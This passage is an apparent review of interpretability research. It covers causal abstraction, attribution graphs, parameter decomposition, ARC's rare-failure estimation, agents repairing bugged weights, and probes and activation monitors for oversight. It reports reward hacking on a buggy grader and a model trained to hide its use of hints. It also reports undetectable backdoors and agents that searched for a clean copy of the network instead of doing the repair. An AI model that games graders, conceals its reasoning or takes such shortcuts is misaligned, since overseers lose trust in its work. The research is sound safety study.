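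Both toy networks violate the assumption that different inputs stay different. In the counting network, (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same h1 and h2, so no mapping can match this layer to an algorithm that stores whether the first input is on. The other exclusive-or network has the same activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so no mapping can find a count in them. A proposed algorithm is therefore ruled out if it stores information that the layer has discarded. Language models offer less of this evidence, because a transformer with random weights almost surely keeps all its inputs distinct if its numbers have unlimited precision, as Sutter and colleagues also prove.

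Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that a computer can find such mappings in practice. In one task, a text introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and breaks off just as Kristi gives something to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The researchers tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest sizes, 160 million and 410 million, learn the task. With a flexible, non-linear mapping, IIA reached 100 per cent in models of every size whose weights were still random. These models had learned nothing about names or giving, so the mapping must have supplied the algorithm. Rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model.

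A smaller network, trained to judge whether two pairs of number lists either both match or both differ, gave a similar result. With rotations, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the network had finished with the intermediate comparisons by then. With non-linear mappings, the drop disappeared. Even in the untrained network, the most complex mapping scored over 80 per cent in the first layer. Mappings for one rival algorithm, which copies the first list, stayed at about 50 per cent. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the mapping, which could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but not 1.28 million. The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but not that it can be learned from a limited number of examples.

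The dilemma in the title is that researchers who allow only linear mappings may miss a mechanism that stores its variables nonlinearly, but if they allow any mapping, they will find whatever algorithm they were looking for.

### Putnam's rock and Chalmers's reply

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that far too many things count as computing under simple accounts of computation, and John Searle made a related argument in 1992. For example, a rock passes through a long series of physical states as it warms and cools. Someone could label those states, in order, as the successive states of any program, and under that labelling the rock has run the program.

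David Chalmers replied that a physical system implements a computation only if each part of the computation's states has a counterpart in the system. The causal relations also have to hold for states the system never entered. That means that if one part had been different, the next state would have differed as the computation specifies. The labels on the rock fail this test because they were attached to one history after it happened.

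Interchange interventions test what a network would do if an internal state were different, and causal abstraction gives each variable its own place in the network. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that these requirements are still too weak if a "place" can be any function of a whole layer. Geiger and colleagues therefore call it an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. It covers fewer systems than Putnam's, because the system must solve the task and keep its inputs distinct, and a rock does neither. Requiring Chalmers's parts to be separate groups of neurons would rule out the theorem's mappings, because each of their variables can depend on every neuron in a layer. It would also rule out the rotations that researchers need for trained networks.

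### Which mappings to allow

Geiger and colleagues would set a loose standard for saying that a network implements an algorithm and a strict one for saying that the algorithm explains the network. One of their examples shows how loose the first standard is. A circuit is given two pairs of objects and has to answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. The natural algorithm judges each pair and then compares the two verdicts. An odd circuit instead computes the final answer directly from all four objects and stores it beside the verdict on the first pair, though it never uses that verdict. The two stored values determine the verdict on the second pair, so a change of variables turns the odd circuit into the natural algorithm. But setting the first verdict in the new variables means rewriting the formula by which the odd circuit computes its answer.

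Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that the odd circuit runs the natural algorithm, because the mapping gives the correct result for every intervention on the algorithm. Many people would disagree. Geiger and colleagues think the trouble is that people usually want an explanation to predict behaviour on untried inputs. For example, a child who judges pairs of shapes and faces by the natural algorithm should also be able to judge pairs of arrows. A mapping that is foreign to the way the system works is unlikely to support such predictions. Linear mappings are a sensible first choice because later layers can easily use information stored that way, though the right restriction on mappings may differ between systems and tasks.

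Sutter and colleagues' own data support this answer. When they trained mappings on one set of names and tested them on another, even complex mappings failed on the random model, but on the trained model the non-linear mapping scored perfectly and the linear one did reasonably well. Geiger and colleagues also cite a study in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict whether a model would handle new versions of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the currency changes from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

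The toy network is a harder case because both of its algorithms use linear mappings and every input of 0s and 1s has already been tried. With both inputs at 0.5, the network outputs 1. The counting algorithm also gives 1, since the sum is 1 and the inputs aren't both fully on. OR minus AND gives 0 if OR means the larger input and AND the smaller, but 1 if OR means the sum capped at 1 and AND means any excess over 1. New inputs can therefore be used to distinguish the algorithms only if someone has defined OR and AND for halves beforehand. Allowing only rotations would exclude OR minus AND, since the directions for P and Q are not at right angles, but nothing about the network's behaviour justifies that restriction.

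*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) argues that linear mappings can also produce false findings. Its example is a hypothetical language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. Someone adds a neuron that registers whether the subject is a man or a woman but connects its output to nothing, so the model's behaviour stays the same. A linear mapping can still combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb, so that swaps make it look as though gender determined the verb.

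In an invented example, the gender neuron g is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", the verb direction n is −0.5 for any singular subject, and the model writes "are" when n is above 0. The mapping uses the variables g + n and g − n. For "the man", g + n is −1.5, and for "the woman" it is 0.5. Copying the 0.5 into the run on "the man", while holding g − n at −0.5, gives g = 0 and n = 0.5. The model now writes "are" because the swap changed the verb direction using information from the gender neuron, which the model ignores.

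In this example, the unpatched model writes "is" after both subjects, which is already evidence against the false algorithm. Testing the same swap on new sentences wouldn't reveal the problem, because the gender neuron and the verb direction work there too. Changing the gender neuron alone would reveal it, because the output wouldn't change. Sutter, Yao and colleagues report that distributed alignment search found such parasite features in two real tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that agreement under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of a model's steps. Generalisation is therefore a better criterion than linearity, but researchers also have to check that the model itself connects the pieces that the mapping combines.

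### Drawing the steps of one pass

All these tests start with a proposed algorithm, but there may not be one for an arbitrary chatbot answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead start from a single prompt and draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that led to the next token. They developed the method at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

The method first replaces the model's feedforward parts with a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and uses many features to approximate the outputs of the parts it replaces. It is trained to use few features at a time, and researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feedforward output of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5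 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

The resulting replacement model is only a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer test model, the best version had the same most likely token as the original on about half of the test prompts, which excluded those that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. To study one prompt, researchers therefore add an error term at each layer, equal to the difference between the real feedforward output and the transcoder's version. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at their values from the real run. The error terms guarantee that the outputs then match exactly, however bad the features are. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same technique, notes that the match holds only for the given input.

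With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight. Each arrow in the graph represents one of these products. Even a short prompt can have millions of them, so an algorithm removes the least influential. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

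In one example, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59 has parallel paths. In one path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" feed a feature for that pair of digits, which feeds features for sums that end in 5. In another, features for the rough size of the two numbers feed a feature for sums near 92. Together, these paths favour 95.

To check this, the researchers changed features in the real model. When they reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" features, the path for rough size was mostly unaffected and the features for sums ending in 5 weakened, as the graph implied. The model answered 98. When they reversed "ends in 9", it answered 91. The experiment is good evidence for separate paths but weak evidence for any exact rule about how they combine. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 8 in 98 (9 + 9 = 18), but it would give 92 in the second case (6 + 6 =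 12), and the researchers themselves warn against such numerology. The experiment also differs from an interchange intervention, because a feature's activation is never negative in an ordinary run.

Larger checks gave mixed results. Across pairs of features, the graph's estimate of the earlier feature's influence on the later one had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the earlier feature off. When the researchers made the same changes in the replacement model and the real one, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The checks in the case studies are coarse because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features and picked the range of layers where the change had the most effect.

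### What the graph leaves unexplained

The error terms appear in the graph as nodes with no inputs. The replacement score measures how much of the output can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node. Suppose the output gets 70 per cent of its input from a feature and 30 per cent from an error node, and the feature gets 80 per cent of its input from a word in the prompt and 20 per cent from another error node. The word then accounts for 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the output, which is the replacement score. Ameisen and colleagues report a score of 0.61 for one representative prompt. The completeness score, a more lenient measure, gives partial credit for important nodes whose inputs are mostly explained, and it was 0.80 for the same prompt. The graph can fail altogether on an unusual prompt. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals,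 almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

Freezing attention hides other steps. When the model was asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answered B. The graph traced this answer to a feature for text that follows "(B)", which doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. The crucial step was selecting which earlier tokens to attend to. Graphs also normally show only active features, so they can miss cases where a model answers a question because something has switched off a "can't answer" feature.

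The steps in the graph also depend on the kind of transcoder. Given the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a chain of seven steps, all of them features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer version differs in causal structure from the model and may therefore hide steps that the model takes. An overseer counting the steps in a single pass would get different answers from the two graphs.

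Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which released software for drawing these graphs on open-weight models, says the graphs only partly reveal a model's steps. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath have since presented replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an index of its interpretability research, lists a July 2025 method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds these explanations to the graphs.

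Work in 2026 has improved the transcoders and tried to reduce the labour of reading graphs. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary between layers, within a total of 360 per token. Compared with giving every layer a fixed share, this raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617 and the completeness score from 0.894 to 0.902 over 100 prompts. More than a third of the influence on the output still came from error nodes. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to help read the graphs. One model screens them for mechanisms that a knowledgeable person would not have predicted from the prompt, and is instructed to give low scores to graphs that merely repeat the prompt's words.

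## What the parameters reveal before the model is run

The parameters govern the model's response to every prompt, so a full understanding of them would extend to inputs that nobody has tried, whereas an attribution graph explains one token of one answer.

### A program that nobody wrote

If a file of parameters is only disposed to produce a process, as Humphreys's account implies, it resembles the text of a program, which specifies what a computer will do. *Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo and colleagues, 2026) calls a neural network "a program, written in weights", and the comparison is good in some ways. Program text and parameters both stay the same from run to run, and people can copy, compare and edit either without running it. Suppose a program contains a line that deletes all files if the date is 1 January. A reviewer can learn this by reading the line, but a tester who only runs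 the program would have to think of trying that date.

The comparison fails because a programmer wrote that line, put the rare case in a visible branch and probably named the surrounding function, whereas nobody wrote a network's weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) points out that the parameters form one long list of numbers with no obvious division into parts. A network does have neurons, attention heads and layers, but these often don't correspond to single computations that a person could describe.

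Even the order of the numbers is partly arbitrary. Swapping h1 and h2 in the counting network, along with their weights, changes the file but not the outputs. A layer with 3,072 such units has more than 10⁹⁰⁰⁰ equivalent orderings, so two files can differ in nearly every position and still specify the same function.

### Every input at once, at a price

Reading the parameters would be most valuable for failures too rare to show up in tests, because the weights that cause them are already in the file before release. If a model fails on one prompt in 10 million, an auditor who runs a million prompts has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures. If the released model answered a billion prompts a day, it would fail about 100 times daily.

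Finding them is hard because nobody can check every possible prompt. Three cases were enough to cover the toy network with 20 inputs, but a similar shortcut for a large model would require the model to have parts that someone can study one at a time.

Trained networks seldom have parts with a single function, because the same weights can serve several. A network can hold more mechanisms than it has neurons if only a few mechanisms are in use at once. This is called superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a design that fits 64 small circuits into layers of 21 neurons, with one circuit active at a time. Each neuron in such a layer belongs to several circuits, so it has several unrelated functions.

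### Reading connections between neurons

Early work on reading weights examined neurons individually. In *Visualizing Weights* (2021), Voss and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. A weight between two neurons is hard to interpret without knowing what the neurons respond to, so they first generated images that strongly activated each neuron. They then displayed the weights between a pair of neurons as a small grid, with one square for each relative position in the photograph.

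In a well-known example from the same research programme, a neuron detects cars. Its weights from a window detector are positive in the upper part of the grid and negative in the lower part, and its weights from a wheel detector show the reverse. A reader can conclude that the neuron responds to windows above wheels, and this holds for any photograph, including those nobody has tested. But the labels "window" and "wheel" came from running the network, and the conclusion is only as reliable as those labels. Another neuron in InceptionV1 responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, so a strong connection from it could carry information about either. The method is even harder to apply to a transformer's residual stream, where individual numbers need not have any meaning.

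### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition writes a network's parameters as a sum of components, without assuming that the components are neurons. It searches for a set in which the network needs only a few components to process any one input. In the counting network, component A could contain all the weights that involve h1, and component B all those that involve h2.

| x1, x2 | Output with A and B | Output with A only | Output with B only | Needed |
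|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | neither |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 | A and B |

These components happen to match the neurons, but in general a component can spread over many neurons or attention heads.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a method of this kind. For each input, it estimated how much every component mattered, kept the few that mattered most, and trained those to reproduce the network's output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) had the same three aims: the components should add up to the original parameters, each input should use as few as possible, and each component should be as simple as possible. To test whether components were needed, it removed random amounts of them. Both papers worked mainly with toy models.

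Bushnaq and colleagues extended the approach to a complete, though small, language model. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each table of weights W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each product uvᵀ is a subcomponent. It measures how strongly the incoming activations point in the direction v and adds that amount of the direction u to the output. Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out. An auxiliary network examines the activations and gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 for the current token. If g is 0, it should be possible to remove the subcomponent wholly or partly without affecting the model's output. If g is 1, the subcomponent has to stay. Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

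loss = β₁·(error under worst-case removals) + β₂·(error under random removals) + β₃·(total importance) + β₄·(frequency of use) + β₅·(size of Δ)

The error is how much the model's predictions change when the subcomponents that supposedly don't matter are scaled down. The scaling is random for the β₂ term, while for the β₁ term it is the most damaging combination found by a search. The β₃ term penalises using many subcomponents per token. The β₄ term also penalises subcomponents that many tokens need, which discourages bundling unrelated functions.

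The error terms test many combinations of removals because a worthless decomposition could pass a weaker test. For every training text, a decomposition could include a component that produces the right output for that text and is labeled as the only one needed there. If the test always removed all the other components together, this lookup table would score perfectly, even though it could be built without looking inside the network. But when the test leaves some of the other components in place, they interfere and the output changes. Testing many combinations plays the same role here as limits on the mapping do in causal abstraction.

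The largest model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has four layers and 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205 are needed per token. Many are readable. Two subcomponents in one attention layer together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Another is active on the first character of emoticons. The researchers changed its u so that it pointed towards the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. This is good evidence that the subcomponent's label is accurate. The edit is less impressive as a way of changing models, since ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better with fewer side effects, and the researchers say that they picked a favourable case.

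The claim that the other subcomponents don't matter is weaker. When only the subcomponents with non-zero importance were kept, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 per cent of its training compute. In the worst-case tests, a 20-step search found a combination of supposedly unneeded subcomponents that shifted the model's predictions by 0.83, on a scale where 0 means no change. A 160-step search found one that shifted them by 25, so some combinations can wreck the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much resistance to such searches to require, because a long enough search can also exploit meaningless noise in subcomponents that really are inactive.

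The method also depends on running the model, since the importances come from activations on ordinary text. If a behaviour occurs only after a trigger absent from that text, the objective does not reward isolating the weights that produce it. Those weights could end up in Δ, which the method treats as unnecessary on every input.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, rely on activations even more, arguing that the weights alone don't determine which of many possible decompositions is right. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), uses one set of switches both to describe the activations and to select the components that act on a token. Its objective is

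loss = (error in the weight table's output) + λ₁·(error in reconstructing the activations) + λ₂·(number of switches on)

ASPD compares each table's output directly with the original table's output, whereas VPD uses only the model's final predictions. The direct comparison makes ASPD practical for larger models. The largest so far is Qwen-3-8B, with about 8 billion parameters, although Cao and colleagues decomposed only one of its weight tables. They decomposed all 72 tables in GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller model.

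To test readability, Cao and colleagues gave a language model acting as judge four texts on which one component was active and a fifth on which a different component was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. The judge succeeded 57 per cent of the time with ASPD's components and 22 per cent with VPD's on Qwen-3-8B, and 68 and 37 per cent on GPT-2 small. VPD was at a disadvantage because its developers designed it to decompose a whole model and Cao and colleagues applied it to single tables, but the result still casts doubt on how well VPD scales.

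Cao and colleagues also studied GPT-2 small on the Juana and Kristi task, in which the model has to name the recipient. Deleting two components from one attention head largely suppressed an attention pattern that earlier research had linked to ruling out the giver's name. But ASPD trades some coverage for readability. Its components only have to reproduce a table's outputs on the training text, and the objective doesn't require them to add up to the table itself.

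### Estimating rare failures without sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wants to use the weights to calculate how often a model will fail, without requiring a person to understand them. A second program would classify the model's outputs as catastrophic or not, and ARC aims to estimate how often it would classify them as catastrophic across all inputs. ARC's *competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose an analysis of the two programs shows that an output counts as catastrophic only when three independent conditions hold, and that each holds for one input in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Checking the conditions separately takes about 3 million samples, whereas waiting for a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸. This method works only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred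 together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

ARC's central conjecture, the Matching Sampling Principle, is that such calculations can always do at least as well as sampling. For any network M there should be an estimator G and an explanation of the network's structure, roughly no longer than the list of parameters, such that for every tolerance ε:

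running time of G ≤ constant × (time for one forward pass) / ε²

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × (variance of M's output)

The allowed time and expected error are those of sampling 1/ε² inputs, so an ε of 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 forward passes. An explanation could satisfy these conditions by simply stating the answer, so ARC's final version requires accuracy on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

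G must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the first 100 inputs tested all give 1. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 results but keep its estimate of 0 for every other input until it had a reason, based on the network's structure, to change it. This caution helps when a model behaves well only on the kinds of inputs testers try.

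For example, the counting network's average output can be estimated from its weights alone. If x1 and x2 are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve) instead of 0s and 1s, their sum has a variance of 2, and a textbook formula gives an average of 0.5642 for h1 and 0.1996 for h2. The average output is therefore 0.5642 − 2 × 0.1996 = 0.165. Estimating it by running the network on random inputs would take about 170,000 samples to bring the typical error down to 0.001.

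In a deeper network, the numbers that enter later layers no longer follow an exact bell curve. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) handle this in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* by passing a summary of the numbers' distribution from layer to layer. The summary contains averages, then covariances (how pairs of numbers vary together), then higher-order quantities that measure departures from a bell curve. They studied plain feedforward networks with random weights, and proved that for a fixed depth and a small enough error, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. They proved this for activation functions simpler than ReLU, but used ReLU in their experiments. At width 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, its most detailed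 version did worse than sampling.

The results for rare events are the most relevant to oversight. Wu and colleagues used a network's weights to estimate how often an output would exceed a threshold, with about as much compute as drawing 5,695 samples. An event rarer than about one in 5,695 will usually not appear in that many samples, and sampling does worse than guessing zero. Their estimate had a relative error below 30 per cent for events 100 times rarer than that.

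In 2026 ARC opened a public contest to improve on these methods. The networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep in phase 1, and 1,024 wide and 16 deep in phase 2 (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026). Wu and colleagues conjecture that their estimator's error depends on depth divided by width, which was 1/8 in phase 1 and 1/64 in phase 2. That would make phase 1 a much harder test. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's survey written with the help of a language model, reports that sampling did better in phase 1 when contestants spread the inputs evenly. One new weight-based method had 77 per cent less error than a version of Wu and colleagues' estimator, but still about eight times as much as sampling with evenly spread inputs.

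All these networks are untrained, with random weights. ARC acknowledges that estimates for trained networks are difficult "even for tiny models", and hopes to produce them by starting from random weights and updating the estimator at each step of training. Real prompts are another obstacle, since no formula describes what people type into a chatbot. ARC also expects that the explanation of a large network could be as long as its parameters and just as incomprehensible to people. An overseer would get a failure rate across all inputs, but would have to trust the estimator without being able to understand the explanation it relies on.

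### AI agents that debug weights

AI systems may also be able to examine weights for people. Faro and colleagues tested this with 42 public networks that have between 1 million and 230 million parameters and do tasks such as classifying text or images and transcribing speech. An AI agent had planted two or three bugs in each network that changed at most 3 per cent of the weights. Their example is a small classifier of handwritten digits, in which one bug makes six units respond to mirror images of their usual strokes and another sends those units' outputs to the wrong places in the next layer.

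A second agent had 25 minutes to repair each network. It could read every weight, write and run Python code, edit up to 3 per cent of the parameters and make 50 forward passes, each on a batch of examples. It could not compute gradients, train the network or see the original weights. Nobody told it that the network had bugs, only that another network of the same design scored higher. Faro and colleagues measured recovery, the share of lost performance that the repair restored:

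recovery = (repaired − modified) / (original − modified)

If bugs lower a classifier's accuracy from 71 to 12 per cent and a repair raises it to 49, the repair has recovered 37 of the 59 lost percentage points, or 63 per cent. A recovery of at least 75 per cent counts as solving the problem.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recovered an average of 80 per cent and solved 30 or 31 of the 42 problems, depending on the attempt. GPT-6.2 Sol came second with 49 per cent, and most of the other 17 models recovered between 10 and 38 per cent. There were 11 problems that no model solved. Progress has been fast, since no model released before September 2026 solved more than one problem. Extra time also helped. On nine of the problems, Google's Gemini 4 Neon recovered 25 per cent in 25 minutes and 83 per cent in two hours.

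Most models edited or named a modified part of the network in at least two thirds of their attempts. This measure of finding a bug is generous because the bugs often affected many layers. When GPT-6.2 Astra named a layer, it was right 85 per cent of the time, but a random choice would have been right 60 per cent of the time. The most common failure was to make a correct edit and then undo it. Faro and colleagues had designed the bugs so that fixing one alone barely raised the score, and 85 per cent of the abandoned edits had shown no gain. Six of the models also searched the computer for a clean copy of the network, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 46 per cent of its attempts. An overseer who relies on an AI inspector would need to watch for such shortcuts.

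The benchmark shows that agents can trace a fault to particular weights and reverse it, but the agents did not work from weights alone. Faro and colleagues accepted only bugs that left the weights looking normal and showed up when the network ran. The agents also had a score that showed something was wrong, and the agent that planted the bugs had confirmed that the same tools could repair them. An overseer looking for a hidden behaviour in a model that scores well on every test would have neither advantage.

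Theoretical work shows that, under widely accepted cryptographic assumptions, a network's weights can contain behaviours that no efficient examination of the finished weights would detect. An overseer therefore cannot certify an arbitrary model as safe from its parameter file alone, however good the tools become. The overseer would need further evidence, such as a record of how the developer trained the model. For this reason, a researcher at ARC argues that reliable inspection will require monitoring training and recording each new structure as it forms in the weights.

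## What can be read from activations, and whether the model uses it

An overseer who cannot certify a model from its weights can still monitor its activations while it runs. The usual approach is to look for a single property, such as whether the model is cheating on a test. If the search succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but the model may not use that information, and the overseer might have been able to learn the same thing from the text.

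### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a small classifier that turns a list of activations into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one place in the model, such as the residual stream for one token after one layer. The probe has a weight for each of these numbers (w) and a constant (b). It multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the products and the constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) then converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. To train the probe, researchers run the model on labelled examples, record the activations, and adjust w and b to make the average penalty small:

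penalty = −ln(p) if the example has the property, and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

For a cheating run, the penalty is 0.05 if the probe's probability of cheating is 0.95, and 3.0 if that probability is 0.05. The model's own parameters do not change.

A simpler method, difference in means, skips the gradual adjustment. If the activations average (3, 1) over cheating runs and (1, 1) over honest ones, the probe's direction is the difference, (2, 0). A new run with activations (2.5, 4) scores 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 4 = 5. This is higher than 4, the score of the midpoint between the two averages, so the probe classifies the run as cheating.

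A probe can detect information that the network doesn't use to produce its output. For example, we can add a neuron, h3 = ReLU(x1 − x2), to the counting network from earlier sections without connecting it to the output. This neuron is active only when the first input alone is on. A probe can detect this case with a weight of 6 on h3, weights of 0 on the other neurons and a constant of −3.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | h3 | y | Probe's probability |
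|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The probe is right in every row, but the network does not use h3, since setting it to 0 leaves y unchanged. The probe also gives no new information to an overseer who can see x1 and x2.

### Checking what a probe has found

Even the claim that information is present in activations needs a control. The residual stream of gpt-oss-120b has 2,880 numbers per token, so a probe on it can almost always separate 2,881 examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. Researchers therefore score probes on held-out examples, where a probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than chance.

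To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers can remove it and see whether the output changes. This formula erases the probe's direction from an activation:

h′ = h − [(w·h)/(w·w)]·w

Erasing anything from a large model may disturb it, so a changed output is weak evidence that the model uses what was erased unless the effect is larger than when a random direction is erased. An unchanged output doesn't prove that the model ignores what was erased. If the next layer takes the larger of two identical neurons' values, erasing one neuron has no effect, though erasing both would. A changed output can also mislead if the probe's direction overlaps with something else that the model uses, as the parasite features in an earlier section did.

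Transfer tests can show that a probe relies on an accidental clue. If every cheating run in the training data is in Python and every honest one is in Java, a probe can score perfectly by detecting the programming language. It will then fail on tasks where both cheating and honest runs use both languages. The probe's weights won't work on a different model, because directions in that model's residual stream have different meanings, but researchers can train a new probe there and see whether the finding holds.

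The remaining check is to give the same job to a classifier that sees only text. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* did this with a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which was learning arithmetic by trial and error. A bug planted in the automatic grader made the grader accept both the correct answer and the number you get by treating every minus sign as a plus. The prompt included that wrong number as a "previous attempt". Within about five training steps, the model stopped calculating and copied the number every time.

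A probe on the activations distinguished copied answers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.998, against 0.54 for a probe trained on shuffled labels. But checking whether the answer matched the number in the prompt classified every answer correctly, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. On the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe scored only 0.565, so it could barely predict copying in advance.

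The experimenter then tried to produce a cheat that would be harder to spot by requiring at least four lines of working, which the grader didn't check. The model never learned to fake the working. It calculated honestly, and its accuracy rose from 78 to 91 per cent. This was one tiny model on one task, so it doesn't show that larger models won't disguise their cheating. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar made a better test case by deliberately training a model to do so. Their model gets 98 per cent of multiple-choice questions right when the prompt contains a hint and 38 per cent when it doesn't, yet its written reasoning never mentions the hint. A monitor that sees only the reasoning would miss this, though one that also sees the prompt would see the hint.

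The choice of text baseline also matters. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared several methods on nine tasks and found that the best were usually probes and classifiers based on TF-IDF, which weights words by how often they occur in a text and how rare they are elsewhere. On six of the tasks, these methods beat monitors built from language models. A probe that outperforms a language model given the transcript may therefore add nothing to a much simpler classifier trained on the same text.

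### Replaying the text without the original activations

In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) asked whether a monitor needs the activations that produced an answer, or whether it can do as well with activations from the same model processing a slightly altered copy of the transcript.

In their main task, a model reads an anecdote from an online forum and judges whether the person who posted it was in the wrong. Each model answers once without a hint and once with a hint from the user that favours a particular answer. The monitor has to tell whether the hint changed the answer:

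y = 1 if the model gives the hinted answer with the hint and the other answer without it

The researchers kept only cases in which the model gave the hinted answer when given the hint. The monitor therefore had to distinguish answers the hint had changed from answers the model would have given anyway. The models answered with a single token and wrote no reasoning.

These monitors are more flexible than linear probes. Each is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights attached to the model. It switches on after the model has answered, for a follow-up question about whether the answer would have changed without the hint. Through attention, it can use the keys and values stored for every earlier token in every layer.

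One set of monitors used the original activations, and the others used activations that the same model produced on three altered versions of the transcript. The first version paraphrased the anecdote. The second kept the text word for word but put it in a single message with speaker labels. The third kept both the text and the chat format but added an instruction that this was a replay of a completed conversation. Every monitor had to predict what had happened in the original run.

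Before the main comparison, Oldfield and colleagues checked that such a monitor can read something found only in the activations. They either added a random vector to the residual stream of Qwen3-14B, two thirds of the way through its layers, or subtracted the same vector, choosing at random. The text gave no clue to the choice, but the trained monitors could identify it. So if the original activations added little in the main task, it would not be because the monitors couldn't read activations at all.

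The table shows the resulting AUROCs, averaged over five training runs.

| What the prediction is based on | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Same text, with a replay instruction | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same text, in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
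| Original answer's margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Asking the model, without training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The original activations helped only slightly. They beat the best altered version by at most 0.014, and by about 0.004 for Gemma-4-12B, which could be chance. The margin is a single number from the original run, the gap between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers. It did nearly as well because a model that gives the hinted answer only slightly more probability than the other would probably have answered differently without the hint.

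In a second task, the models had to decide whether to accept a proposed code change after reading a planted note claiming that a human had already approved it. The original activations scored about 0.01 higher than the best altered version in both models. The margin was far less reliable than in the first task. On Qwen3-14B it scored 0.56 and the monitor scored 0.94, while on Gemma-4-12B it scored 0.82 and the monitor scored 0.80.

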